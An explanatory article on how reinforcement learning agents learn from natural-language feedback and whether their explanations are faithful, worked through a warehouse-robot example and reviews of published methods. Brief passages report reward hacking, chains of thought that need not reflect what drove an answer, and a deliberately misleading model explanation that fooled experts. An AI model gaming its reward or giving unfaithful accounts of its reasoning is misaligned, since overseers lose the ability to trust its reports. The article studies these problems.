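# What natural-language feedback reveals about the policies learned by reinforcement learning agents

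## Policies, rewards and feedback given in words

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that reflects how well it did, and changes so that the number tends to rise. For most of the field's history, the number came from a game score or a formula that an engineer wrote. People now also train, correct and judge agents in ordinary language or readable code. Many of them hope that readable feedback will both improve performance and produce behaviour that people can understand.

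The hope that natural-language feedback will reveal what an agent has learned depends on four conditions. The feedback has to describe what training actually rewards. The agent's behaviour has to depend on the feedback's content. What the agent learns from the feedback has to determine how it acts in other situations. And when someone explains an action in words, the explanation has to give the real reason for it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and where they fail depends a good deal on how training changes the agent.

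### Agents, policies and rewards

Take a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse where some of the floor tiles are wet. At each moment the robot is in a state (its position, whether it holds a box, which tiles nearby are wet) and it picks an action, such as moving one tile or setting the box down. The policy is the rule by which it picks. Usually the policy is a neural network, whose numerical weights turn a state into a probability for each possible action. The reward is +1 for delivering a box and −1 for each wet tile the robot crosses, and the sum of the rewards over a whole run is the return. (Many systems also shrink later rewards a little, so that quick deliveries count for more. The example ignores this.)

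A direct route over two wet tiles returns 1 − 2 = −1, and a dry detour returns +1. A delivery across a single wet tile returns 0, and so does a run in which the robot never leaves its charging dock. A training algorithm that uses only returns cannot distinguish those two runs, although the robot's behavior in them is almost entirely different.

Suppose a robot takes a detour around a wet floor to deliver a box, and its trainer says "good, you kept off the wet floor". The sentence identifies which feature of the run the trainer approved of, whereas a reward of +1 would not distinguish it from other features, such as the run's length, the aisle the robot used or the fact that the box arrived. Whether this information affects the policy depends on how the training procedure uses the sentence.

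The standard way to turn returns into a changed policy is the policy gradient. For any action the robot has just taken, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the weights so that the same action becomes more probable in the same state. The algorithm moves the weights in that direction, by an amount proportional to the return:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the vector of weights, α is the step size, R is the return, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s. A negative return reverses the step and makes the action less likely.

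Suppose the robot faces a single fork, with a dry way and a wet way, and one weight θ sets the probability of taking the dry way at 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the odds are even. With a deliberately large step size of 1, a trip by the dry way (return +1) moves θ to 0.5, which raises the probability of the dry way to about 62%. A trip over two wet tiles (return −1) makes the wet way less likely and happens to give the same 62%. Nothing in this calculation represents water, so if the dry way is also the left turn, the update equally favours turning left.

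In practice, engineers estimate the return the policy usually gets in a situation and subtract this baseline from the actual return. This makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the run went than expected.

### Training by comparing attempts

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a run is a complete answer. If the model can also search the web, edit files or run programs, the run includes those steps and their results.

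Proximal policy optimization, an older method, gets the baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy network, that is trained to predict returns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes that second network. The model attempts the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. The 2024 work used 64 answers per question, and the company's later reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 16. *LEEPS* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for training on tasks with checkable answers.

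The advantage of an attempt in GRPO is

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, each wrong one about −0.58, and the eight numbers sum to zero. The update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. (A cap on how far one update can move a probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, keep the steps small.)

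GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO therefore cannot identify which tokens were responsible for the outcome. If an attempt reaches the right answer with a muddled third step, GRPO reinforces that step along with the rest.

If all the scores in a group are equal, every attempt sits exactly at the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. For right-or-wrong scores the chance of this is easy to work out. With success rate p and N independent attempts, all of them succeed with probability p^N and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the group carries no signal with probability

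p^N + (1 − p)^N

For a hard problem with p = 0.05 and groups of N = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95^8, or about 0.66, so the model learns nothing from about 66% of the groups. That share is under 1% at p = 0.5 and stays below 17% for success rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The wasted groups therefore come mainly from problems the model almost never or almost always solves.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, apply this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each with the share of 64 attempts that one fairly small language model got right. The formula predicts that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of eight, and that 17% still would with groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independence introduces little error here. They also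 describe 11.2% of the problems as yielding no signal at any group size, because the model solved them either never or every time. That is probably a little too strong, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% would still show no successes in 64 attempts about half the time. The success rates also come from one frozen model, and they would keep changing during a real training run.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, deals with silent groups by sampling extra prompts and discarding any group in which all scores agree. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other methods, including one that predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and one that derives a training signal from the model's uncertainty at each token.

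The attempts in a silent group can still differ. *TRCA* (2026), which concerns language-model agents on long tasks, points out that eight failed attempts may have failed in eight different ways, but their final outcomes cannot rank them. Its method relies on feedback about individual steps. This limit of outcome scores is one practical reason to use words in training. A trainer who watched eight failed deliveries could say that in one of them the robot kept to the dry tiles until the last turn, which the eight identical scores do not show.

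### Where the scores come from, and what else there is to read

For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a simple rule that anyone can read. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the rule used to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. One part of the reward checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and another part, with equal weight, checked that the output followed a set format. Most of what people want from an assistant has no such rule, so trainers instead use a reward model, a network that takes in a text and returns a number. It learns from human or AI judgements, typically of which of two responses is better, to give the preferred response the higher number.

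A judge is a language model that assesses an agent's output with a score, words, or both. Its verdicts can supply the reward directly or serve as training data for a reward model. DeepSeek took the second approach to train R1 for helpfulness. It had an existing language model judge pairs of responses four times each with the order shuffled, averaged the results, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek trained the reward model on the remaining pairs, about 66,000 in all, and used that model's scores as the reward when training R1. It did not use such reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

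Chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer or action. R1-Zero was instructed to write its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. The reward depended only on whether the tags were present and the answer was correct, not on what the reasoning said. Training still shaped the reasoning, because its tokens received the advantage computed for the whole attempt. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the engineers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, accepting a slight loss in performance. R1's reasoning is therefore readable partly because of this reward, and a readable chain of thought may not be a faithful account of what produced the answer.

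Researchers can examine a network without relying on text by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For the warehouse robot, they would record the activations as it approaches wet and dry tiles, train the probe to tell the two cases apart, and test it on new recordings. If the probe succeeds, the network carries information about wetness, but it might still choose the robot's route on other grounds.

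### Where words can enter

Writers use "feedback in language" for quite different things. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) covers instructions given before a task, corrections spoken while a robot is moving, and descriptions of what matters in a scene. It reports a distinction from Sumers and colleagues between instructions, which give information about the policy ("take the left aisle"), and descriptions, which give information about the reward ("stepping on wet tiles loses a point"). The trainer's "good, you kept off the wet floor" combines praise with a description but does not tell the robot what to do next time.

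For today's agents, most of which are built on language models, the more useful question is when they receive the words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), classifies the field's methods by this timing and by what the words change.

Words can define the task before any policy runs by specifying the goal, what the agent perceives, which actions it has, and what counts as success. In the warehouse example, a manager could have written "deliver the boxes and keep off the wet floor", and a language model could have turned that into a few lines of reward code with a +1 and a −1 in them. This code is symbolic feedback, meaning feedback or reward in a formal language such as code or logic. Tayal and colleagues warn that a more detailed description does not necessarily help. The translation into goals, actions and rewards must be precise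 enough for the agent to act on.

Words can also guide a single attempt. If the trainer calls out "wet floor ahead, go left" and the robot can process speech, it may turn left, but its weights don't change, so the next run starts from the same policy. The effect can last longer if the system stores the comment as a note and supplies it again on later runs. Bad notes can persist in the same way, and the survey lists the spread of old mistakes through stored memories as a known problem.

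A trainer's comments can also be used as training data to update the weights of the robot's policy, which affects everything the robot does from then on. Methods that do this differ in how much of the wording they keep, from the full critique down to a single score.

Tayal and colleagues illustrate all this with a coding agent fixing a bug in a software project. The bug report defines the goal, and the project's test suite implicitly supplies the reward. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and fine-tune the model on them, so an error message that guided one revision can also contribute to a later change in the model's weights.

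The difference in timing also affects what an outsider can check. If words defined the task, an outsider can inspect the specification or reward code. If they guided one attempt, the text is still in the agent's input, and anyone with access can change a word and run the attempt again. If the agent was trained on the words, only the weights remain, and a person can't look up the trainer's sentence in them. The warehouse comment came after the delivery, so it could not have steered that run, but it can still become a note for the next one or material for training.

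The survey defines verbal feedback so broadly that it includes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. People ranked pairs of responses, and a reward model turned the rankings into numbers. The survey presents this as a success for training on "verbal preference judgments", but the policy received only numerical scores.

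## What it means to call an agent interpretable

"Interpretable" can describe the feedback people give an agent, the reward used to train it, the policy it learns, or its account of its own actions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word for several different properties, often without defining it, and asked them to tie any claim about interpretability to a specific definition. Anyone who calls a reinforcement learning agent interpretable also has to say which of the four they mean, because a person may be able to understand any one of them without understanding the others.

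### Four things a person might read

Suppose a trainer comments on each delivery a warehouse robot makes, and a reward model turns every comment into a number used to update the robot's policy, which is a neural network. Anyone can read a comment like "good, you kept off the wet floor". But the reward model and the policy are both large collections of weights that people can't read, and the robot has no way to describe what it did.

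If the engineers drop the trainer and go back to a few lines of reward code, they can read the whole reward but not the policy. If the dry route was also the left turn, the code doesn't show whether the network learned to stay dry or just to turn left.

The policy could also be the only readable part. Engineers might search through short steering rules and keep whichever scores highest under an opaque reward model. Under the chosen rule, the robot might move to a dry neighbouring tile if there is one and the next tile is wet, and otherwise head for the delivery point. Anyone could predict the robot's path from this rule, but nobody could explain why it scored highest.

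An agent can give a readable explanation of its actions even when the process that chose them is opaque. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which a reinforcement learner chose the actions and a separate model, trained to reproduce explanations from human players, described the strategy in words. A similar system for a warehouse robot might output "I went round because the floor was wet" because a person would have said so, even if something else made the robot turn.

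Anyone deciding whether the robot can safely work near people needs to know about its policy. The feedback, the reward and the robot's account matter to them mainly as evidence about that policy.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the decision. If a robot says "I went round because the floor was wet", its explanation is very plausible, but it is faithful only if the wetness caused the robot to turn.

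Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness. If people understood a model well enough to check an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

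Simulatability has two meanings in this literature. For Lipton, a model as a whole is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The robot's short steering rule passes this test, but its neural network does not. In the second sense, simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the agent will do in new situations. This meaning is more useful for policies that are far too large to step through. It goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" and proposes experiments to measure it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is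 correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change to get a different one.

People may predict a model's output correctly without using the explanation, so a test of explanations needs a baseline. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 trained undergraduates predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews and income records, before and after seeing explanations. They compared five methods and found clear gains in very few cases. The largest gain, about 11 percentage points on the income records, came from a method that approximates the model around one input with a simple linear formula. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

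Those explanations were mostly lists of weighted features and examples. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers in ordinary sentences. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco rarely eat pork, but it also said it is not hard to find pork belly there. Across the study's yes-or-no questions, predictions that readers drew from an explanation matched the model's answers about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions.

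Results from 2026 are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers carried useful predictive information for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using other language models as readers. In that study, the explanations of two Qwen models gave no improvement over the transcript alone. After training to explain themselves, the Qwen models produced explanations that helped weak readers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends on the explanation, the reader and the set of situations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models used in place of human readers can bypass the explanation altogether.

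### Words that fit an action and words that produce it

Suppose the robot now runs on a language model that writes one line about the left aisle at each fork and then turns. In the logs, it turned right in 96 of the 100 cases where it had written "the left aisle is wet", and left in 95 of the 100 where it had written "the left aisle is dry". These lines have behavioural faithfulness, meaning that they match the robot's observed behaviour. But the camera image might be producing the line and the turn separately, in which case the robot would turn the same way if it wrote nothing.

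An engineer can find out by stopping the robot after it has written its line, replacing the line, and letting it carry on. The quantity to measure is

p(a | do(z = z′), o)

Here a is the action, such as turning right, and o is the observation, everything the robot's sensors deliver at that moment. The robot wrote the reason z, and the engineer replaces it with z′. The probability of the action, given whatever is to the right of the bar, is p. The operator do(·), from causal inference, means that the engineer has set the reason to z′ by hand and left the observation unchanged.

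Causal faithfulness requires that replacing the robot's stated reason change its action in the way the new reason implies. Suppose the robot faces a wet aisle and the engineer overwrites its line with "the left aisle is dry". If the robot acts on its stated reason, it should now usually turn left. If it still turns right 96% of the time, the line had no influence. The logs are not enough to test this, because without the do operator the formula refers to occasions on which the robot itself wrote "dry" in front of a wet aisle, and there may be hardly any.

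The formula simplifies one given for driving policies in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026). Their version is strict because it lets the observation affect the action only through the written reasons. A robot would fail if its action depended partly on the line it wrote and partly on the camera directly. The size of the change in p gives a graded measure, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

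Overwriting a reason only makes sense if the reason comes before the action. For a post-hoc explanation, which the robot or another model produces after the turn, the tester has to change whatever the explanation names. If the explanation is that the floor was wet, the tester can dry the floor and see whether the robot goes straight on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this type for explanations that pick out parts of an input. Comprehensiveness is how much the decision changes when the tester removes those parts, and sufficiency is how close the decision stays to the original when the tester keeps only those parts.

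### Where the definitions come apart

A complete printout of the robot's weights and the operations that combine them would be a true explanation of any turn it makes. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that such an explanation is always available for a neural network. One of their examples, an image classifier called ResNet, performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single picture, which would take a person more than 300 years at one operation per second. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but 300 years is too long by any sensible reading. The printout is perfectly faithful, but it would help a human reader predict almost nothing. Lipton adds that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree has the same problem, so the form of a policy does not guarantee that people can follow it.

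An explanation can also be false and still predict well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but do not use race directly. Because these factors are correlated with race in the data, an explanation that cites race could match the predictions closely and still be wrong about what the model computes.

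In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then built an explanation of it that left both out and cited features such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can agree with a model on all the data and still mislead in this way.

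The warehouse robot example has the same weakness. If every leak so far has been in the right-hand aisle, the explanation "it keeps off wet tiles" will correctly predict the behavior of a robot that has only learned to turn left, until there is a leak on the left. A test of simulatability has to include situations in which the stated reason and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together.

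An explanation could correctly predict what an agent does in every possible situation and still misdescribe the mechanism. For example, one robot might calculate its route at each fork while another looks it up in a table, and the two might always behave identically. The difference would matter to an engineer who has to repair the robot, even if a warehouse manager could ignore it. Chen and colleagues class simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, because much research counts an explanation as faithful if a person or machine can recover the model's outputs from it. Rudin's false explanation would count as largely faithful under that usage, which is a good reason to keep Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

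Interventions can also mislead when an action has several sufficient causes. Suppose the left aisle is wet and a pallet also blocks it, and either would be enough to send the robot right. The robot writes "the left aisle is wet" and turns right. The engineer changes the line to "the left aisle is dry", but the robot still turns right because its camera shows the pallet. In the notation above, p(right | do(z = "dry"), o) stays close to 1, just as it would if the line had no influence. If the pallet were removed from o, the same change to the line might send the robot left. So one intervention that leaves the action unchanged does not show that the stated reason was false. The engineer has to repeat it with the other possible causes removed.

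The robot's explanation in that example is true but incomplete. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that some definitions of faithfulness require an explanation to include everything that mattered, some to exclude everything that did not, and some to do both. The robot's explanation includes nothing irrelevant but omits the pallet. It scores well on sufficiency, because the water alone would have made the robot turn, and badly on comprehensiveness, because the robot would have turned even without it. A reader would also wrongly expect the robot to go left once someone had mopped the floor.

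### The argument from readable feedback

Written out as an argument, the hope behind readable feedback has four premises:

1. The feedback is readable.
2. What the feedback describes is what training rewards.
3. The policy takes up what the feedback describes.
4. What the policy took up settles how the agent acts in other situations.

Therefore, someone who reads the feedback can know the policy.

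Knowing a policy means knowing what the agent will do, so the conclusion is a claim about simulatability. It doesn't require anything in the network to resemble the trainer's sentence, which makes it easier to test than a claim about the network's inner workings. Researchers could show one group of people the feedback and some recorded runs, show another group only the runs, and compare how well the two groups predict the agent's behavior in a new warehouse.

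Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks, because people can read the same sentence and expect different behaviour. For example, people who read "Keep off the wet floor" may disagree about whether a damp tile counts. Chen and colleagues asked annotators what a model's explanation implied for related questions. Although the annotators had passed a qualifying exam, they agreed only moderately on factual questions and less on questions about which of two replies people prefer.

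Premise 2 would be false if the reward model gave a high score to any comment containing the word "good". Premise 3 would be false if the network would have changed in the same way after a different comment. The natural test of premise 3 is to swap the comment and train again.

Premise 4 is demanding because "settles" rules out any influence from anything else the policy has learned. A robot might have learned to avoid water and also, from the reward for deliveries, to hurry. The trainer's comments do not cover what happens when the only quick route is wet. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations precisely where the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, for example because nobody can list all the ways a system might fail. A trainer's comments are similarly incomplete because they cover only what the trainer noticed, and nobody may have noticed the habits that would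 most worry a safety engineer.

There is another route to the policy, which is to ask the agent, or a model that has watched it, why it acted. This route does not depend on premises 2 to 4. It needs a different one:

5. The explanation states what produced the action.

Premise 5 is a claim of causal faithfulness, which readers' approval cannot establish. The premise also concerns only one action. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, which covers the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, which covers a system's general patterns. A true account of why an agent turned as it did at one fork leaves most of its policy unknown, unless the same reason also operates at other forks.

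In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) tries to cover the whole policy by having a language model summarise many runs of a reinforcement learning agent. Users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, which is evidence that the summaries are plausible. She notes that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to tell whether it matches what the agent does.

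Either route can succeed without the other. A robot that had learned only to turn left might give that as its reason. Premise 5 would then hold, even though the trainer's comments about water misdescribed the policy. A robot that cannot produce language might still satisfy the other four premises.

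## The claim that feedback in natural language makes behaviour interpretable

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using reward models to train agents on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They argued that this separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it, so anyone who understood the reward would know what the agent was optimising for, even without understanding its policy.

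"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" suggests that language "might lead to substantially better interpretability". A reward model that represented situations in words might generalise in ways people could predict, and words might suit abstract concepts better than visual techniques. The paper also warns that a reward model's internal representations might not correspond to short phrases by default. Engineers would probably have to train the model to make them correspond, without producing rationalisations.

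For example, suppose the warehouse robot's reward model gives low scores to dark patches in the camera image, and wet floors usually look dark. The engineers train the model to attach a phrase to each score, and they keep the phrases that people find convincing. The model will learn to output "wet floor", but its scores will still depend on darkness, so a shadow on a dry floor will get a low score and the same label. The engineers would notice only if they tested the model on such a shadow.

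Even a correct interpretation of the reward would not establish what policy the agent had learned, as with the robot that learned only to turn left. Leike and colleagues treat trust in the reward model and trust in the policy as separate problems. Other researchers have made bolder claims about the training data, the agent's reasoning or the agent as a whole. Four of their methods show how much evidence supports these claims.

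### Turning a teacher's remarks into a reward

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), pairs of people played a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and afterwards typed any message they liked. The researchers collected messages from 104 pairs over ten rounds, then built artificial learners to take the first player's place.

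The simplest learner processes a remark in three steps. First, an off-the-shelf program scores how positive the wording is, on a scale the researchers stretched to run from −30 to 30. Second, the learner works out which objects the remark is about. "I think Yellow is bad" names a feature, "Top left would have been better" points to the objects in one corner, and "Keep it up excellent" refers to whatever the robot has just collected. Third, the learner adjusts its estimate of what each kind of object is worth, so that the estimates account for the teacher's tone:

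ζ = f · w + noise

Here ζ is the sentiment score, w is the list of estimated values, and f gives the share of the remark that concerns each kind of object, with the shares adding up to 1. The noise has a variance of 0.5. Each estimate starts at 0 with a variance of 25, which puts about 95% probability on the true value being between −10 and 10.

One teacher wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued", which scored +13. The whole remark concerns light-blue squares, so their estimated value becomes

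13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5) ≈ 12.7

and the variance drops from 25 to about 0.49. The learner is now almost certain about light-blue squares and knows nothing about anything else.

Suppose the robot then collects one light-blue square and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scored +17. The learner weights the two objects equally, so it predicts a sentiment of 0.5 × 12.7 + 0.5 × 0, or about 6.4. The actual score is 10.6 points higher, and the update assigns most of that difference to the object whose value is less certain. The value of light-blue squares rises slightly, from 12.7 to 13.1, while that of yellow circles rises from 0 to 19.3. The robot now prefers yellow circles, although the teacher may have been praising only the square.

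Nobody could find this mistake by reading the teacher's two remarks, but it is obvious from the nine learned values, which cover three colours and three shapes. The policy is equally simple. The learner draws a set of values from its current beliefs and picks the best of the 124 combinations of objects that the robot has time to collect, so someone who knew the nine values could predict most of the robot's choices. This is about as favourable a case for the claim as possible, since knowing the reward amounts to knowing the policy when no part of the policy is learned separately. If the policy were a neural network, knowing the reward would not guarantee knowing the policy.

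The remarks themselves are a weaker guide to behaviour. About 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism of what the robot had done, 34% contained a description of the objects, and 6% contained a suggestion of what the robot should have done instead. A reader who hasn't seen the run can't tell what behaviour "Keep it up excellent" refers to.

A second learner also used what the teachers left out. After each remark, it lowered its estimates for every kind of object the remark didn't mention, on the assumption that people mention what matters. When 148 new participants taught the artificial learners live, this one earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, against 34.7% for the literal learner. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, had earned 44.3%. So the best artificial learner relied partly on things nobody had written. A third learner, a small neural network that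 estimated the nine values directly from the words and the run, earned 35.0%. It mishandled remarks that described a feature as bad, so a person who read such a remark could easily have expected the wrong behaviour.

Sumers and colleagues measured game scores, which show that the learners recovered useful values. They made no claim about whether teachers understood the robot better. They could have tested this in the same game by asking two people before each round to predict what the robot would collect, one who had read the remarks and one who had only watched the earlier rounds.

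### Reasons attached to approved actions

In longer tasks, such as finding a lettuce, slicing it, washing it and putting it in the fridge, an agent may get no reward until the end. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify the useful steps along the way. They began with a policy trained to copy demonstrations and let it attempt various tasks. They converted what the agent saw into text, and GPT-4 read stretches of up to 20 steps and listed the steps that had helped. They then trained a much smaller language model, the feedback model, to reproduce these judgements. The feedback model then judged the policy's actions, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate the approved ones.

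Strictly speaking, this is imitation learning, because the update uses no reward. In policy-gradient notation, though, an approved action counts as +1 and every other action as 0.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen, a set of text-based science experiments and a navigation task using Google Street View images of Manhattan. They used the feedback model in environments it had not seen in training and gave the policy one round of practice there, with no new demonstrations and no further help from GPT-4. Compared with the policy that only copied demonstrations, the share of tasks completed rose from 62.6% to 74.6% in the kitchen, from 45.8% to 49.3% in the science experiments and from 57.5% to 62.8% in the navigation task.

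The claim about interpretability concerns a second version of the feedback model, which gives a reason with each verdict. If the instructions are to turn at a stop sign and the agent has just reached one, the model might output "yes because you found the stop sign where you are supposed to turn". A person can read the reasons and check the examples before the policy learns from them. Adding reasons only slightly reduced the model's agreement with GPT-4. In the kitchen task, its F1 score fell from 93.2 to 92.0, where 100 means that the model approved exactly the steps GPT-4 did. The drops in the other two tasks were similarly small.

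Those scores cover only the verdicts, not the reasons. The researchers checked a small sample of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 82 of its 98 approvals. However, they judged only whether the steps were useful, and they checked GPT-4 rather than the small model that trained the policy. Zhong and colleagues also write that interpretable feedback promotes users' trust in the data and the resulting policy, but they present no user experiment to support this.

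The policy is also never trained on the reasons, because its training data consist of instructions, observations and approved actions. When GPT-4 reviewed an attempt to put two candles in a drawer, it advised the agent not to close drawers unnecessarily. Such advice would help a reader predict an agent's behaviour if the agent learned from it. But the policy learned only from the list of approved steps, so it could have gone on closing drawers unnecessarily.

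Another comparison shows how little the policy's success can reveal about the feedback behind it. The researchers repeated the labelling with Llama 2, a weaker model, and judged only 48% of the steps it approved in the science experiments to be useful, compared with 78% for GPT-4. Yet policies trained on the two sets of labels completed 47.0% and 47.1% of the science tasks. (The hand-checked samples were small, and in the kitchen the weaker labels did hurt, with completion falling from 64.1% to 56.0%.)

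People can read the feedback here and so see how the training examples were selected. This is useful for quality control, since a reviewer could delete bad examples before training. To test whether the reasons in the feedback help reviewers find bad examples, the researchers could have planted some wrongly approved steps and counted how many more of them people caught with the reasons than without. Testing whether the reasons reveal the policy would require a different experiment, in which people predict the trained agent's next action in an unfamiliar kitchen.

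### Value functions written as text

More ambitiously, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* to replace the numbers inside reinforcement learning with words. They were responding to agents such as AlphaZero, which plays Go at a superhuman level for reasons that even professional players struggle to work out. They note that people, by contrast, can put their strategic reasoning into words before they act.

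Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a value function, V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s under its current policy. If the warehouse robot reaches a fork and picks at random between a dry route worth +1 and a wet route worth −1, the value of the fork is 0. The dock also has a value of 0 if the robot never leaves it. Feng and colleagues replace the number with a description, which for the fork might be "left reaches the delivery point dry, right crosses two wet tiles". A reader can use the description to tell the fork from the dock and to see what is good or bad about the fork.

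The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation expresses this as

V(s) = E[r + γ V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards, and E is an average over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. The version in words is

V_L(s) = G₁(G₂(d, V_L(s′)))

Here d describes a single step, including the action, the reward and the next state. G₂ is a language model that replaces the addition by combining this description with the text already written about the next state. G₁ is a language model that replaces the average by merging the results from several sampled steps into a single evaluation.

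In the remaining component, policy improvement, an ordinary algorithm can choose the available action with the highest value. In the language version, a model reads a written evaluation of each action, writes an analysis and names the best action. The policy is itself a language model that writes out its thinking before it acts.

Repeated Bellman updates on numerical values are known to converge to the true value of a policy. Feng and colleagues do not prove this for text. They describe their equations as analogies and leave the theory for later work. A written evaluation can therefore be fluent but wrong, and repeating the procedure is not guaranteed to correct the error.

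The first test used a grid of 16 squares with goals in two opposite corners. GPT-4 started with no information about the other squares and updated its evaluations four times. Readers can follow the learning in the text, because information about the goals spreads outward from square to square with each round. By the end, the evaluations identified the best move from every square.

The policy under evaluation moved at random, and GPT-4 was asked to describe how well it would do. GPT-4 described the best moves instead. The researchers took this as a sign that the model could improve a policy without being asked to. But a person who relied on the text to predict the agent's behaviour would have wrongly expected it to take the shortest path.

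The second test used Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. After four rounds, the average value of the policy rose from 0.062 to 0.327, about 60% of the best possible 0.555. Feng and colleagues attributed the shortfall to GPT-4's tendency to make things up, since a false statement about one square gets copied into the evaluations of its neighbours.

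Their published example from this game shows why such text is hard to rely on. The evaluation of one square lists moving right among the immediate risks, because the agent could end up in a hole. The analysis that follows recommends moving right because it "avoids immediate risks". Under the game's standard rules, the agent slides to one side or the other of its chosen direction two times in three. From that square, moving up is the only choice that cannot put the agent in a hole immediately, and the analysis rejects it. The text is easy to read and shows which move the agent will make, but the stated reason is wrong.

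In a longer paper with the same title, *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) went beyond prompting. They trained a small language model to comment on positions in Breakthrough, a board game in which each side tries to get a pawn to the other side's home row. The comments described positions as played by a strong search program. To check them, the researchers simulated many games from each position and compared the results with the side that the comment favoured. The trained model was right on more than 85% of new positions, compared with 61% for the best untrained model and 50% for guessing.

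This is the closest any of the four methods comes to testing whether the text is true, and the result is good. But it tests only the verdict. A comment could correctly favour White and still be completely wrong about why White has the advantage.

The researchers also trained an agent to play noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and the agent's win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. A larger model compares the written evaluations of several moves and produces an improved line of reasoning and a move. The agent learns to reproduce both, whereas the policy in the language feedback models learned only the actions. Even so, an agent that has learned to write a good reason and then make a good move may not choose the move because of the reason.

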